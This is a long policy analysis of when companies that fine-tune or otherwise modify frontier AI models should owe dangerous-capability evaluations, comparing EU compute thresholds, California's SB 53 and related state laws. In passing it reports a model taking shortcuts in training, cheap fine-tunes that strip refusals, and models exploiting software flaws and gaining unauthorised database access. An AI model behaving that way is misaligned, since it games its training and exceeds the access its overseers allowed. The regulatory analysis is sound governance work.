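The broadest downstream duty to evaluate would cover every company that holds the weights of a frontier base model, regardless of who trained it or what the company plans to do with it. The main argument for this is that the risk comes from what the model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so equally well from a hosting company's server. The base model also lacks the protection of refusal training.

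A rule that covered only labs would also give them a reason to move work to other companies. Williams and colleagues imagine a developer that is barred from training on certain datasets and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on them. They suggest putting the duty on whoever has economic control of the work instead of on the legal entity that carries it out.

That would deal with a subsidiary but not an independent partner, and companies do train models together. SpaceX, which has included Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February, agreed this year to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying its AI arm had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months. Nothing suggests they did so to avoid a rule, but a law that applied only to "the developer" would have to define which of the two companies that was.

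The remaining argument for having the downstream company evaluate is that only it knows what it changed in the model and what data and tools it used. Cursor could catch its model taking shortcuts in training because it had designed the exercises. An upstream developer can test for the modifications it expects, but it can't predict all of them, and customers may have good commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

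These arguments show that every copy of a frontier model needs a valid evaluation, but not that every holder has to run one. Hosts that serve the same unmodified model can share one good test of its capabilities, and each only has to check its own filters and account controls. When a company has changed the model, nobody else can say whether the old result still applies. Each holder should therefore be able to point to an evaluation that fits its version, and a company that changes the model should get a new one when its changes could have made the old result wrong.

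### How many companies, and at what cost

An obvious objection to covering downstream companies is that there are so many of them. More than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023, up from about 1,000 early that year. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that Foundry, its platform for building on more than 11,000 models, had 100,000 customers. Foundry is a broader service than Azure OpenAI, and its customers include companies that deploy models without modifying them, so the two figures don't measure growth in the number of companies that modify models. They do indicate roughly how many companies a careless definition could cover.

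Counts of published models support the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cited over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them modified versions of others. Hugging Face (2026) says the total passed 2 million in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives for its Qwen family of open models alone. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of about half that, 151,448, with roughly 200 more appearing each day.

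No regulator could review all of these, but none would need to. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1 per cent. These figures measure downloads, not companies, but they suggest that a rule limited to derivatives of frontier models would exempt most derivatives.

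Far more companies use a frontier model through an interface than hold a copy of one, and the developer or cloud host can do much of the checking for those that use an interface. On its previous quarterly call, Microsoft said that 5,000 Foundry customers had used open-source models. That figure includes customers who used the models unchanged.

The cost of compliance matters more to a small company than how many others have to comply. A fixed cost that a large lab would hardly notice could keep a start-up out of the market. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that rules covering the whole chain can overwhelm small firms, while large ones are better able to shape those rules to their advantage. Williams and colleagues worry that if many more companies had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them or enough staff at the regulator to read them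 carefully. The safety cases that matter most could then get less attention than they do now.

A narrower duty would answer part of this objection. A company that has made a modest change could rely on the developer's safety case and show only that it still covers the changed model. The companies that change a model most also tend to have the most money. Cursor's training effort was several times larger than the one behind its base model, and with a price of $60 billion, the company could afford a serious evaluation.

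Exempting every small company would still be a mistake. As Williams and colleagues point out, a company's size is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. The difficult case is a small biotechnology firm with unusual laboratory data and a downloaded frontier model, which might add a real danger but be unable to pay for the test that would reveal it. The upstream developer or a public institute may then have to run the evaluation, with the firm supplying the modified model and a description of its changes.

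### Whether downstream companies have the skill and access

A downstream company may also be unable to do a good evaluation, however much it spends. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources than the companies that build on their models. These companies know the setting in which people will use the model, but they depend on the provider's assurances about how it behaves. A company that can access a model only through the developer's interface can't test a version without refusals unless the developer allows it. Some dangerous-capability tests are also unsafe to run without specialist precautions.

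The law could require upstream developers to share their test methods, the known limits of their models and the conditions under which their safety cases hold with downstream companies. Williams and colleagues recommend much of this as voluntary guidance, including that developers provide or suggest tests for modified models. They also note that a company with the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce risks than one that fine-tunes through an interface. Companies with the weights, which developers can control least, may therefore also be the most able to run their own tests.

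That doesn't answer the objection completely. A company can have full access to a model and still employ nobody who knows how to test whether it could help with biological weapons. It is reasonable to make such a company responsible for getting a competent evaluation, but not to require its own staff to carry it out.

### The power that upstream control gives to labs

Making developers police their customers would avoid many of these problems, but it would give a few large companies more say over who can build on their models. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said it had "a new level of accountability" for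 how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

OpenAI sells a competing product, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument", although developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. Both explanations may be true. An outsider can't easily separate a safety decision from a commercial one when a company has both motives, and a law that required developers to cut off risky customers would make this even harder.

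Defenders of upstream duties can reply that labs already have this power, since OpenAI acted under a contract, not a safety law. A regulator could even limit that power by setting the grounds on which a developer may refuse access and giving customers a right of appeal. Customers also have alternatives. Microsoft says the number of Foundry customers building with models from several providers has grown fivefold since the start of the year. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on upstream control alone. If the modifier owed its duties directly to a regulator, the developer would have less need or excuse to supervise a rival.

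### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers who defend open models ask what an evaluation should compare a model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite, Kapoor and colleagues argue that policy should look at marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology, such as a search engine or a closed model. If a textbook already explains a dangerous procedure clearly, a model that explains it again adds little marginal risk.

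CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies similar reasoning to dangerous-capability evaluations. It describes each would-be attacker's path to causing harm as a ladder with missing rungs. The attacker's own skills and resources supply some rungs, the model adds others, and the remaining gaps keep the attacker from causing harm. A high score on a biology test therefore means little by itself. An evaluator has to find out whether the model supplies a rung that the attacker lacked.

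For downstream companies, this argument would rule out much testing. If anyone can download several models that are equally capable in a dangerous field, another derivative with the same ability adds almost no risk, and an expensive evaluation of it would protect nobody. OpenAI's gpt-oss study fits this reasoning, since it compared the modified model with open-weight models already available.

But marginal risk is a way of judging a test result, so someone still has to run the test. A modifier can't claim that its model adds nothing new unless someone has measured what the model can do. The starting point for comparison also moves with each new model. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and evaluators accept each one for that reason, the total increase after ten models could be large even though no single comparison raised concern. An evaluator can reduce this problem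 by also comparing the model with a fixed threshold, as most company safety policies do.

### How aviation and medicine handle later changes

Other industries have had to decide what happens when one company changes another's approved product. In the US and the EU, a company needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets safety rules, before putting an aircraft or a major component into commercial use. Anyone modifying a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that fits new wing tips to save fuel. The company has to test and document how the wing tips affect the whole aircraft, because a sound part can still make a plane unsafe.

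Aviation regulators apply lighter requirements to minor changes to an aircraft's design than to major ones. Minor changes are those with no appreciable effect on things like weight, balance or structural strength. If a change is extensive enough, regulators may require a new type certificate.

Two parts of this system would work well for AI. The company that makes the change must show that the result is safe, and it can build on the original approval instead of starting again. The amount of work also depends on the size of the change. A modest fine-tune would need a short check against the developer's safety case, whereas a change on the scale of Composer 2 would need its own evaluation.

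The comparison also fails in other ways. A supplemental certificate adds to an existing official approval, which most AI models don't have. Aircraft engineers can usually tell which changes affect safety, but a small, cheap fine-tune can remove a model's refusals, so the size of a modification is a much poorer guide to its risk. Authorities can also ground a modified aircraft, but they can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

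The dangers also differ, because certification mainly checks whether an aircraft will fail in normal use, while dangerous-capability evaluations largely test what a hostile person could do with a model that works perfectly. Williams and colleagues offer a closer comparison for misuse in the EU's rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives, which require suppliers to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. These upstream duties work better for models accessed through an interface than for weights that anyone can download.

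Medical regulation offers a useful idea for models that change often. In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to a licensed drug and notify the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major one. The US Food and Drug Administration also has nonbinding guidance on changes a manufacturer plans in advance. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the change if it fails the acceptance criteria. This is close to a pause commitment for a single update.

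No regulator could approve every version of a model that Cursor updates several times a day, but it could approve the training procedure, the tests each version must pass and the limits beyond which the company has to stop. The EU AI Act already does something similar for high-risk systems, where retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

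The rules for generic drugs are harder to adapt. A generic manufacturer has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, but most modifiers change a model to make it different. They would need to show that the model has improved at the intended task without becoming more dangerous, which is harder to prove than equivalence.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues would combine all three options, in order. Governments should issue voluntary guidance now, for both developers and modifiers. When governments regulate upstream developers, the rules should require developers to consider how customers might modify their models, identify which changes would raise the risk unacceptably, and put safeguards in place where feasible. Governments should regulate modifiers only if some of them can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

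Even then, the rules would cover only companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. Such a company would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the increase, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs.

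This order makes sense if governments impose the upstream duties, but most haven't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that duties generally depend on how an AI system is used rather than on what the model can do. The EU is an exception and requires testing of models it considers to pose systemic risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies choose which models to submit. Where a government has no upstream rules, a downstream duty has nothing to reinforce, and a company that modifies a model may have no proper evaluation to build on.

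Since 2025, developers and regulators have mostly spoken and acted in line with the upstream approach. OpenAI says that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and that the integration "provides for safety at scale". Williams and colleagues found that developers' terms often forbid attempts to get round safety features, and that some disclaim liability for what customers change. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few of those who modify models to come under its rules for general-purpose models. Chae and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the Korean company Naver, want developers of open-weight models to put their use policies into the licence, so that the limits bind whoever builds on the model. Outside industry, publications from the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 and the Partnership on AI in 2024 had already suggested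 that downstream modifications might need their own measures.

### What evidence would change the recommendation

Williams and colleagues say that the case for regulating modifiers would grow stronger if modified models caused enough harm despite guidance and upstream duties. When they wrote, they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce". The closest examples were deepfakes. Modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had made realistic deepfakes easier to produce, and reporters had described deepfakes in sexual abuse and political smears, but nobody had shown that modified models produced those images.

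The prominent developments of 2026 don't include the missing example. Composer 2 is evidence of added capability but not of harm, and the California case concerns models and agents that OpenAI operates itself.

However, the scarcity of verified cases is weak evidence that modified models are safe. Investigators and reporters tend to ask what someone did with an AI system, not whether another company had altered the model inside it, and they might not be able to find out if they did ask. Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose in a standard form which other models shaped their own, and Cursor did not name the base model of Composer 2 when it launched.

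Past harm is also a poor trigger for this kind of rule. It suits frequent, limited harms such as deepfakes, where regulators can respond as cases accumulate. With biological weapons or large cyberattacks, the first verified case could be the disaster that the evaluation should have prevented. Measured gains on tests in those fields, or near misses that companies report, would give regulators earlier grounds to act. Regulators would need a way to collect this evidence, so there is a good case for introducing registration and incident reporting for the largest modifiers before any duty to run full evaluations.

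## Drawing the line that brings a company into scope

Any duty on modifiers, from registration to a full evaluation, must define who owes it. A company should be able to tell whether the duty applies to it before it spends money on training. Williams and colleagues propose that the criterion for inclusion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not bring in too many companies.

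### Five possible criteria

Legislators could base the line on the compute a company adds, the total compute used to train the finished model, whether the company alters the safeguards, how much capability it adds, or how much money it earns. None of these passes all four tests.

| Criterion | Does it track risk? | Can the company measure it? | Can companies game it? | Does it catch too many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
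| Compute added | Loosely | Yes, from its own records | Yes, by splitting the work or training a new model on the old one's answers | No, if the line is high |
| Total compute | Loosely | Only if it knows the upstream developer's figure | Yes, in the same ways | Yes, if any change to a very large model counts |
| Safeguards altered | Closely, where the model was safe only because it refused | Only by testing | Yes, by not looking, if the rule depends on knowledge | Yes, if accidental weakening counts |
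| Capability gained | Most closely, if the tests cover the dangerous field | Only with costly tests | Yes, by testing with a weak setup | Depends on the field and the margin |
| Revenue | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes, through spin-offs, unless the rule counts the whole group | No |

Compute is popular with legislators because it can be calculated. A company multiplies the number of its chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. A thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP if they run for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed. For many language models, an outsider can also estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, but only if the developer has published both numbers.

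Compute is a flawed criterion because it measures how much training a company did, but not what the training was for. Months of training on legal documents may add no dangerous capabilities.

The capability a company adds to a model is the criterion closest to what a regulator cares about, but the company would have to run much of the evaluation to find out whether it was required to. A short screening test would reduce the work, though it would miss abilities that only thorough elicitation brings out.

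Williams and colleagues also list an option under which a modifier would come into scope only if the conditions behind the developer's safety case no longer held for the modified model. This fits the purpose well because it directly tests whether the old result still applies. But it requires the developer to have written a safety case and shared it, so for now it could work with only a few upstream developers.

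### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act requires the "provider" of an ordinary general-purpose model to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that modifies a model therefore has to evaluate it only if the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

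The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

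If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, including evaluation. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The same argument applied to Composer 2, for which Cursor reported compute of about nine times the Commission's threshold.

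The Commission made the threshold relative because it wanted to treat companies that train on the same data alike, whatever the size of the model. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would cover a company that trained a large model on a modest data set but not one that trained a small model on the same data.

Many developers keep their training compute secret, so a company that modifies a model may be unable to calculate a third of the original figure. The guidelines set a fallback threshold for companies that cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. The threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose,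 provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

Even known compute figures are approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. If a developer reports 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could lie between 2.1×10²⁵ and 3.9×10²⁵, so the one-third threshold could lie between 0.7×10²⁵ and 1.3×10²⁵. A modifier that adds an amount of compute within that range can't be sure whether it has crossed the threshold.

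The guidelines are not binding on companies or courts. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, and each case still needs its own assessment. A modifier below the one-third threshold could in principle come into scope if its change was significant, and a modifier above the threshold could argue that its change was not significant.

When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission deliberately set a threshold that it expected few modifications to reach, and it described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". According to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when technology, the market or its own enforcement experience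 makes it necessary. In May 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still carried the July 2025 version.

### California's 10²⁶ line

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law has no separate rule for companies that modify existing models. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train one.

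A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This second threshold matters for evaluations because only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and summarise the results when they release a model. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most of the act's requirements depend on both thresholds.

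A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ operations without having to do a risk assessment. The Legislature seems to have accepted this. In its findings, it wrote of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models may one day pose serious risks and require more legislation.

The hard case is a company that pushes another developer's model over the compute threshold. The act counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the Carnegie Endowment all describe the count as cumulative. So if one company trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations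 and another adds 2×10²⁵, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model.

The second company is not necessarily a frontier developer. That term covers someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specification. The second company used only 2×10²⁵ operations, so on a narrow reading it is outside the act.

The definition can also be read more broadly because it refers back to the specification for the model, which includes the original training run. On this reading, whoever takes the total past 10²⁶ operations has met the specification, no matter who did the original training. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" gives this reading some support, since the Legislature could have written "its own" instead of "a".

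The narrow reading is more convincing. Under the broad one, any company that materially modified a model already at 2×10²⁶ would become a frontier developer, even if it added only a thousandth of the compute. That is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. But under the narrow reading, oddly, a frontier model can exist without any frontier developer, if the upstream company stopped below the threshold and the modifier's own compute was also below it. The act's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, so a company in this position should treat its status as disputed.

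### New York, Illinois and the vetoed SB 1047

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two with California's act as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It adds duties for covered companies, chiefly a yearly independent audit, but does not change who is covered. According to the same article, the law will probably affect business customers indirectly, through new disclosure documents and contract terms, even though it places no duties on them.

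New York came closer to drawing a different line. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if that training used more than $5 million of compute. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act nearer to California's.

California had also considered a more explicit rule for modifiers in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of especially advanced systems to assess their risks under the oversight of a new state division. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the bill defined fine-tuning as a separate activity. The final text set the threshold for original training at 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

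That second line would have avoided the dispute over SB 53, because it counted only what the modifier itself had spent. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that contained it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he said the bill overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, and he commissioned the expert report that shaped SB 53. His objections were to the bill's stringency, so they are not evidence against a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

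### Four companies under the EU and California rules

Four hypothetical companies each build on an existing model. A, B and C start from a model that another developer trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and D starts from a larger one trained with 9×10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tunes modestly, which would take a thousand of the chips described above about two weeks. B's training would take ten thousand of those chips six weeks. C builds an agent around its model and does no training, and D trains for longer than B.

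| Company | Base model (FLOP) | Compute added (FLOP) | Added, as a share of the base | Total (FLOP) | EU one-third rule | California's 10²⁶ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10²⁵ | 5×10²³ | 1.7% | 3.05×10²⁵ | Outside | Outside |
| B | 3×10²⁵ | 1.5×10²⁵ | 50% | 4.5×10²⁵ | Inside | Outside |
| C | 3×10²⁵ | None | 0% | 3×10²⁵ | Outside | Outside |
| D | 9×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | 22% | 1.1×10²⁶ | Outside | Disputed |

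In the EU, Company B counts as a provider because it modified its base model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is one third of the compute used to train the base. B must also evaluate its model, because the base is classed as having systemic risk. California's act doesn't cover B, because the finished model's total training compute is less than half the act's threshold for a frontier model.

D falls outside the EU rule because it added less than 3×10²⁵ FLOP, one third of the compute used to train its base model. Yet D added more compute than B did, and to a stronger model. The Commission's reason for a relative threshold is sound when the aim is to treat small and large models alike. It is less persuasive for dangerous capabilities, because D's base model may already be close to a dangerous level. In California, D comes into scope only if the act counts the earlier developer's compute towards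 D's own. Even then, D must assess risks only if its group has annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU has a similar gap at a lower level of compute. Suppose the base model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train and the modifier added 2×10²⁴. The total passes the systemic-risk threshold, but the addition is again 22 per cent of the original compute, so the modifier doesn't become a provider under the indicative criterion. The upstream provider's model was below the threshold. Unless the Commission steps in, nobody has to evaluate the finished model.

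The model rules are so narrow that neither would cover Company C even if it had given the model a command line, a collection of known software flaws and permission to work for days. Two other EU rules could affect the company.

One line in the AI Act concerns AI systems, the products that companies build from models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification results in a high-risk AI system may become its new provider. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as screening job applicants, so an agent for testing network security may not qualify. The duties that come with high-risk status also differ from testing for dangerous capabilities.

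The other rule is little known and could apply to a company that only deploys a model. If an upstream developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and a downstream company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission treats the downstream company as the model's provider. C could then be required to evaluate the model even if it has done no training. A developer can therefore move the entire duty to its customers by adding a sentence to its terms.

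### The three-question test

Williams and colleagues turn their narrow duty on modifiers into a test for regulators that relies less on compute. If the original model is not already in scope, the modifier isn't either, because the purpose is to reinforce the rules on upstream developers, not to extend them to more models. If the original is in scope, the company that modified it is covered if it intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if it has other reasons to believe that its changes could have produced an unacceptable risk.

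Regulators could list the signs that count as "other reasons". Williams and colleagues suggest an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a model much more capable than the original at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a substantial amount of compute. They say the compute figure might start very high, for example at 10 per cent of the threshold that brings an upstream model into scope. They would also allow an exemption from the safeguards question if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

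Applied to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that 10 per cent would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For a base model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's one-third rule sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times higher. A figure that Williams and colleagues meant as cautious would therefore bring more companies into scope than the EU's current rule does.

Run against the four companies in the EU, where both base models are in scope, the test gives different answers from the one-third rule:

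- A is out on compute, at half of 10²⁴. If it knowingly strips out the model's refusals, it is in, although it added less than 2 per cent to the original training.
- B is in on compute alone.
- C is out unless the developer has warned against this kind of agent, or the agent is much better than the original at tasks in a dangerous field.
- D is in on compute alone, since 2×10²⁵ is twenty times the suggested figure.

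These answers match the risk better. The test covers a cheap fine-tune that removes refusals, and it treats D at least as seriously as B. It also exempts the many companies that do what A does without affecting safety.

In California the same test would cover none of them. Both base models are below 10²⁶, so the answer to the first question is no and the regulator stops there. D is again the awkward case, because its own training takes the model over the threshold. A regulator could fix this by asking whether either the original or the finished model is in scope, which would depart slightly from the principle behind the first question.

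The test is also weaker than it looks against a company that avoids checking its model. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests but the company never checked, it has not "knowingly" altered anything. The last question helps, because a regulator can say which facts should give a company reason to worry. But the most important sign for C would be a measured gain in capability, which C has only if it has tested for it. Requiring a basic check of the model's refusals and its skill in the relevant field would make it harder for companies to plead ignorance.

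Williams and colleagues acknowledge that modifiers can't always measure their compute accurately, and suggest using the amount of fine-tuning data instead. That would be easier to record, but no better as a guide to risk. They also accept that the test leaves the first judgement to the company, which they think is necessary because modifications vary so much and change so quickly.

### When the base model's compute is secret

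The fallback in the EU guidelines can change a company's legal position even if the company does nothing differently. D is outside the one-third rule if it knows that its base model took 9×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If it doesn't know and cannot make an estimate, its threshold drops from 3×10²⁵ to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and the 2×10²⁵ it added is about six times that. D would then have to do an evaluation because another company didn't disclose the base model's training compute. The fallback doesn't change the position of A or B.

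This errs in a reasonable direction, since modifiers that don't know their base model's compute face more scrutiny and so have a reason to ask for the figure. But a company in D's position can escape the duty by finding a high estimate of that compute, when a low one might bring it in. The guidelines require companies to document their assumptions, but that helps only if someone reviews them.

California has no fallback rule for a company that doesn't know how much compute went into its base model, and such a company can't tell whether the total has passed 10²⁶ operations. This hardly matters on the narrow reading of SB 53, because the company needs to count only its own compute. An advantage of that reading, and of SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, is that a company can apply them without anyone else's help.

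### Distillation

A company can also obtain much of a strong model's ability through distillation, which doesn't require the model's weights. The company collects the strong model's answers and trains a new, usually smaller model on them. Under the guidelines, the compute spent training the strong model need not count towards the new model's total.

Suppose a company distils a parent model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP and uses 2×10²⁴ FLOP to generate the answers and train on them. If the answers are private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate them, including answers the company discarded, as well as the compute used for training. The total is a fifth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company must do an ordinary provider's paperwork but no evaluation. If the answers were already public, the Commission wouldn't count the compute used to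 generate them, because nobody could reliably tell the answers from other public text.

The one-third rule is little help either, because the company has trained a new model rather than modified the parent. If it started from a small open model, the rule would compare its training compute with that small model's. That could make the company a provider but would not by itself put it in the upper tier. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it would first need to learn that the model was dangerous.

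SB 53's definitions don't mention distillation. The argument that training on a model's answers is a "material modification" of that model is weak, because the parent model is left unchanged. Adding the parent's compute to the total would cover too many companies. Much of the text on the internet now comes from language models, so a company that trained on a little of it would inherit the compute of every model involved. New York's 2025 bill took a better approach by setting a minimum amount that the company must have spent on distillation, although a threshold in dollars will cover less work if computing gets cheaper.

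### Work split between companies

The revenue test in SB 53 counts affiliates, meaning companies that control each other or share an owner, but the compute test does not mention them. If one subsidiary trained a model with 7×10²⁵ operations and a sister company added 5×10²⁵, the group would have a model trained with 1.2×10²⁶. On the narrow reading, neither subsidiary has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might decide that the parent company had "initiated the training" of the whole model, but the act would be clearer if it counted affiliates in both tests. Nothing in its definitions suggests that the Legislature left them out of the compute test on purpose.

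The EU rule is stronger here. The Commission treats later training by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the rule still covers training that a subsidiary does on its parent's orders. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. That could leave the duty with the developer even though the customer chose the data.

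Independent companies are harder to deal with. Suppose three of them modify a model of 3×10²⁵ FLOP one after another, and each adds 0.9×10²⁵. None has added a third of the compute of either the original model or the version it received, but together they have added 90 per cent of the original. If the companies are unconnected, none of them has gamed the threshold, and the last may not know what the first did. Williams and colleagues' suggestion that responsibility should follow economic control would help with affiliates but not with this chain. That would require a record of added compute that is passed on with the model, so that whichever company takes the total past one third knows it has done so. The EU's documentation duties don't supply that record, because a modifier below the one-third threshold isn't a provider and so owes no documentation.

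### Gains without training

Every rule based on training compute misses improvements that involve no training. Several enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues improved performance as much as a large increase in training compute would, without any further training. They used more compute each time the model ran, but neither the EU nor California counts that. The EU also leaves out compute for auxiliary models, so a company could train a second model to check the main model's answers without having to report anything.

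How much this matters is uncertain. METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests that a customer's software often adds little to what a competent tester would have found. But the rules miss any added capability, whether large or small, and a scope rule can't assume that every upstream developer tested competently.

A short list of dangerous activities would draw the line more precisely than counting the compute a customer spends on running the model, which would mostly catch companies with many users. Williams and colleagues mention that a regulator might forbid modifiers to fine-tune a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Such fine-tuning could instead bring a company into scope, as could connecting a model to equipment that makes chemicals or DNA, or building an agent to attack live networks. A company would know whether it was doing these things, and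 few companies are. Some would describe their data or tools misleadingly, and the list would need regular revision, but compute thresholds have the same faults.

### Who decides on SB 53's definitions next

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to change the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether the act covers it, whether outsiders can verify the answer, and what similar thresholds exist in federal law and international standards. These factors mostly concern measurement, and they don't include how companies might game a definition.

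In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi, Sophie Williams and others to carrying out SB 53. It lists which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Its summary names no new threshold, but it reports that since the act passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and it describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. If that is the purpose, a definition that leaves out large modifiers would undermine it, because the state would learn least about the part of the industry where evidence is already scarce.

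New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the core elements of the state bills are inspiring a possible federal one. Any law that uses the same definitions will leave the same doubt about company D.

The Department of Technology could remove most of that doubt by recommending two changes. First, the act could count a modifier as a frontier developer if its own training passes a set amount and the finished model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, with affiliates' compute included. Setting that amount at 10²⁵, one tenth of the main threshold, would cover Company D but not a company that fine-tunes a frontier model for two weeks on a thousand chips. Second, the act could cover any company that removes a frontier model's safeguards or does one of the listed dangerous activities, regardless of how much compute it uses. Company B would still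 be out of scope in California, because its finished model is below the state's threshold for a frontier model. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a model trained with 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP can do, which can't be determined from compute alone.

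## Running the evaluation at a company that did not train the model

Company B, our hypothetical company that modified a base model using half as much compute as the model's original training, has to evaluate the result under EU rules. It didn't build the original, may never have run a dangerous-capability evaluation, and may depend on a competitor for the information it needs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code, is the nearest thing to official instructions. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and B is now one of them. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, but the Code and research on evaluations together provide most of a procedure.

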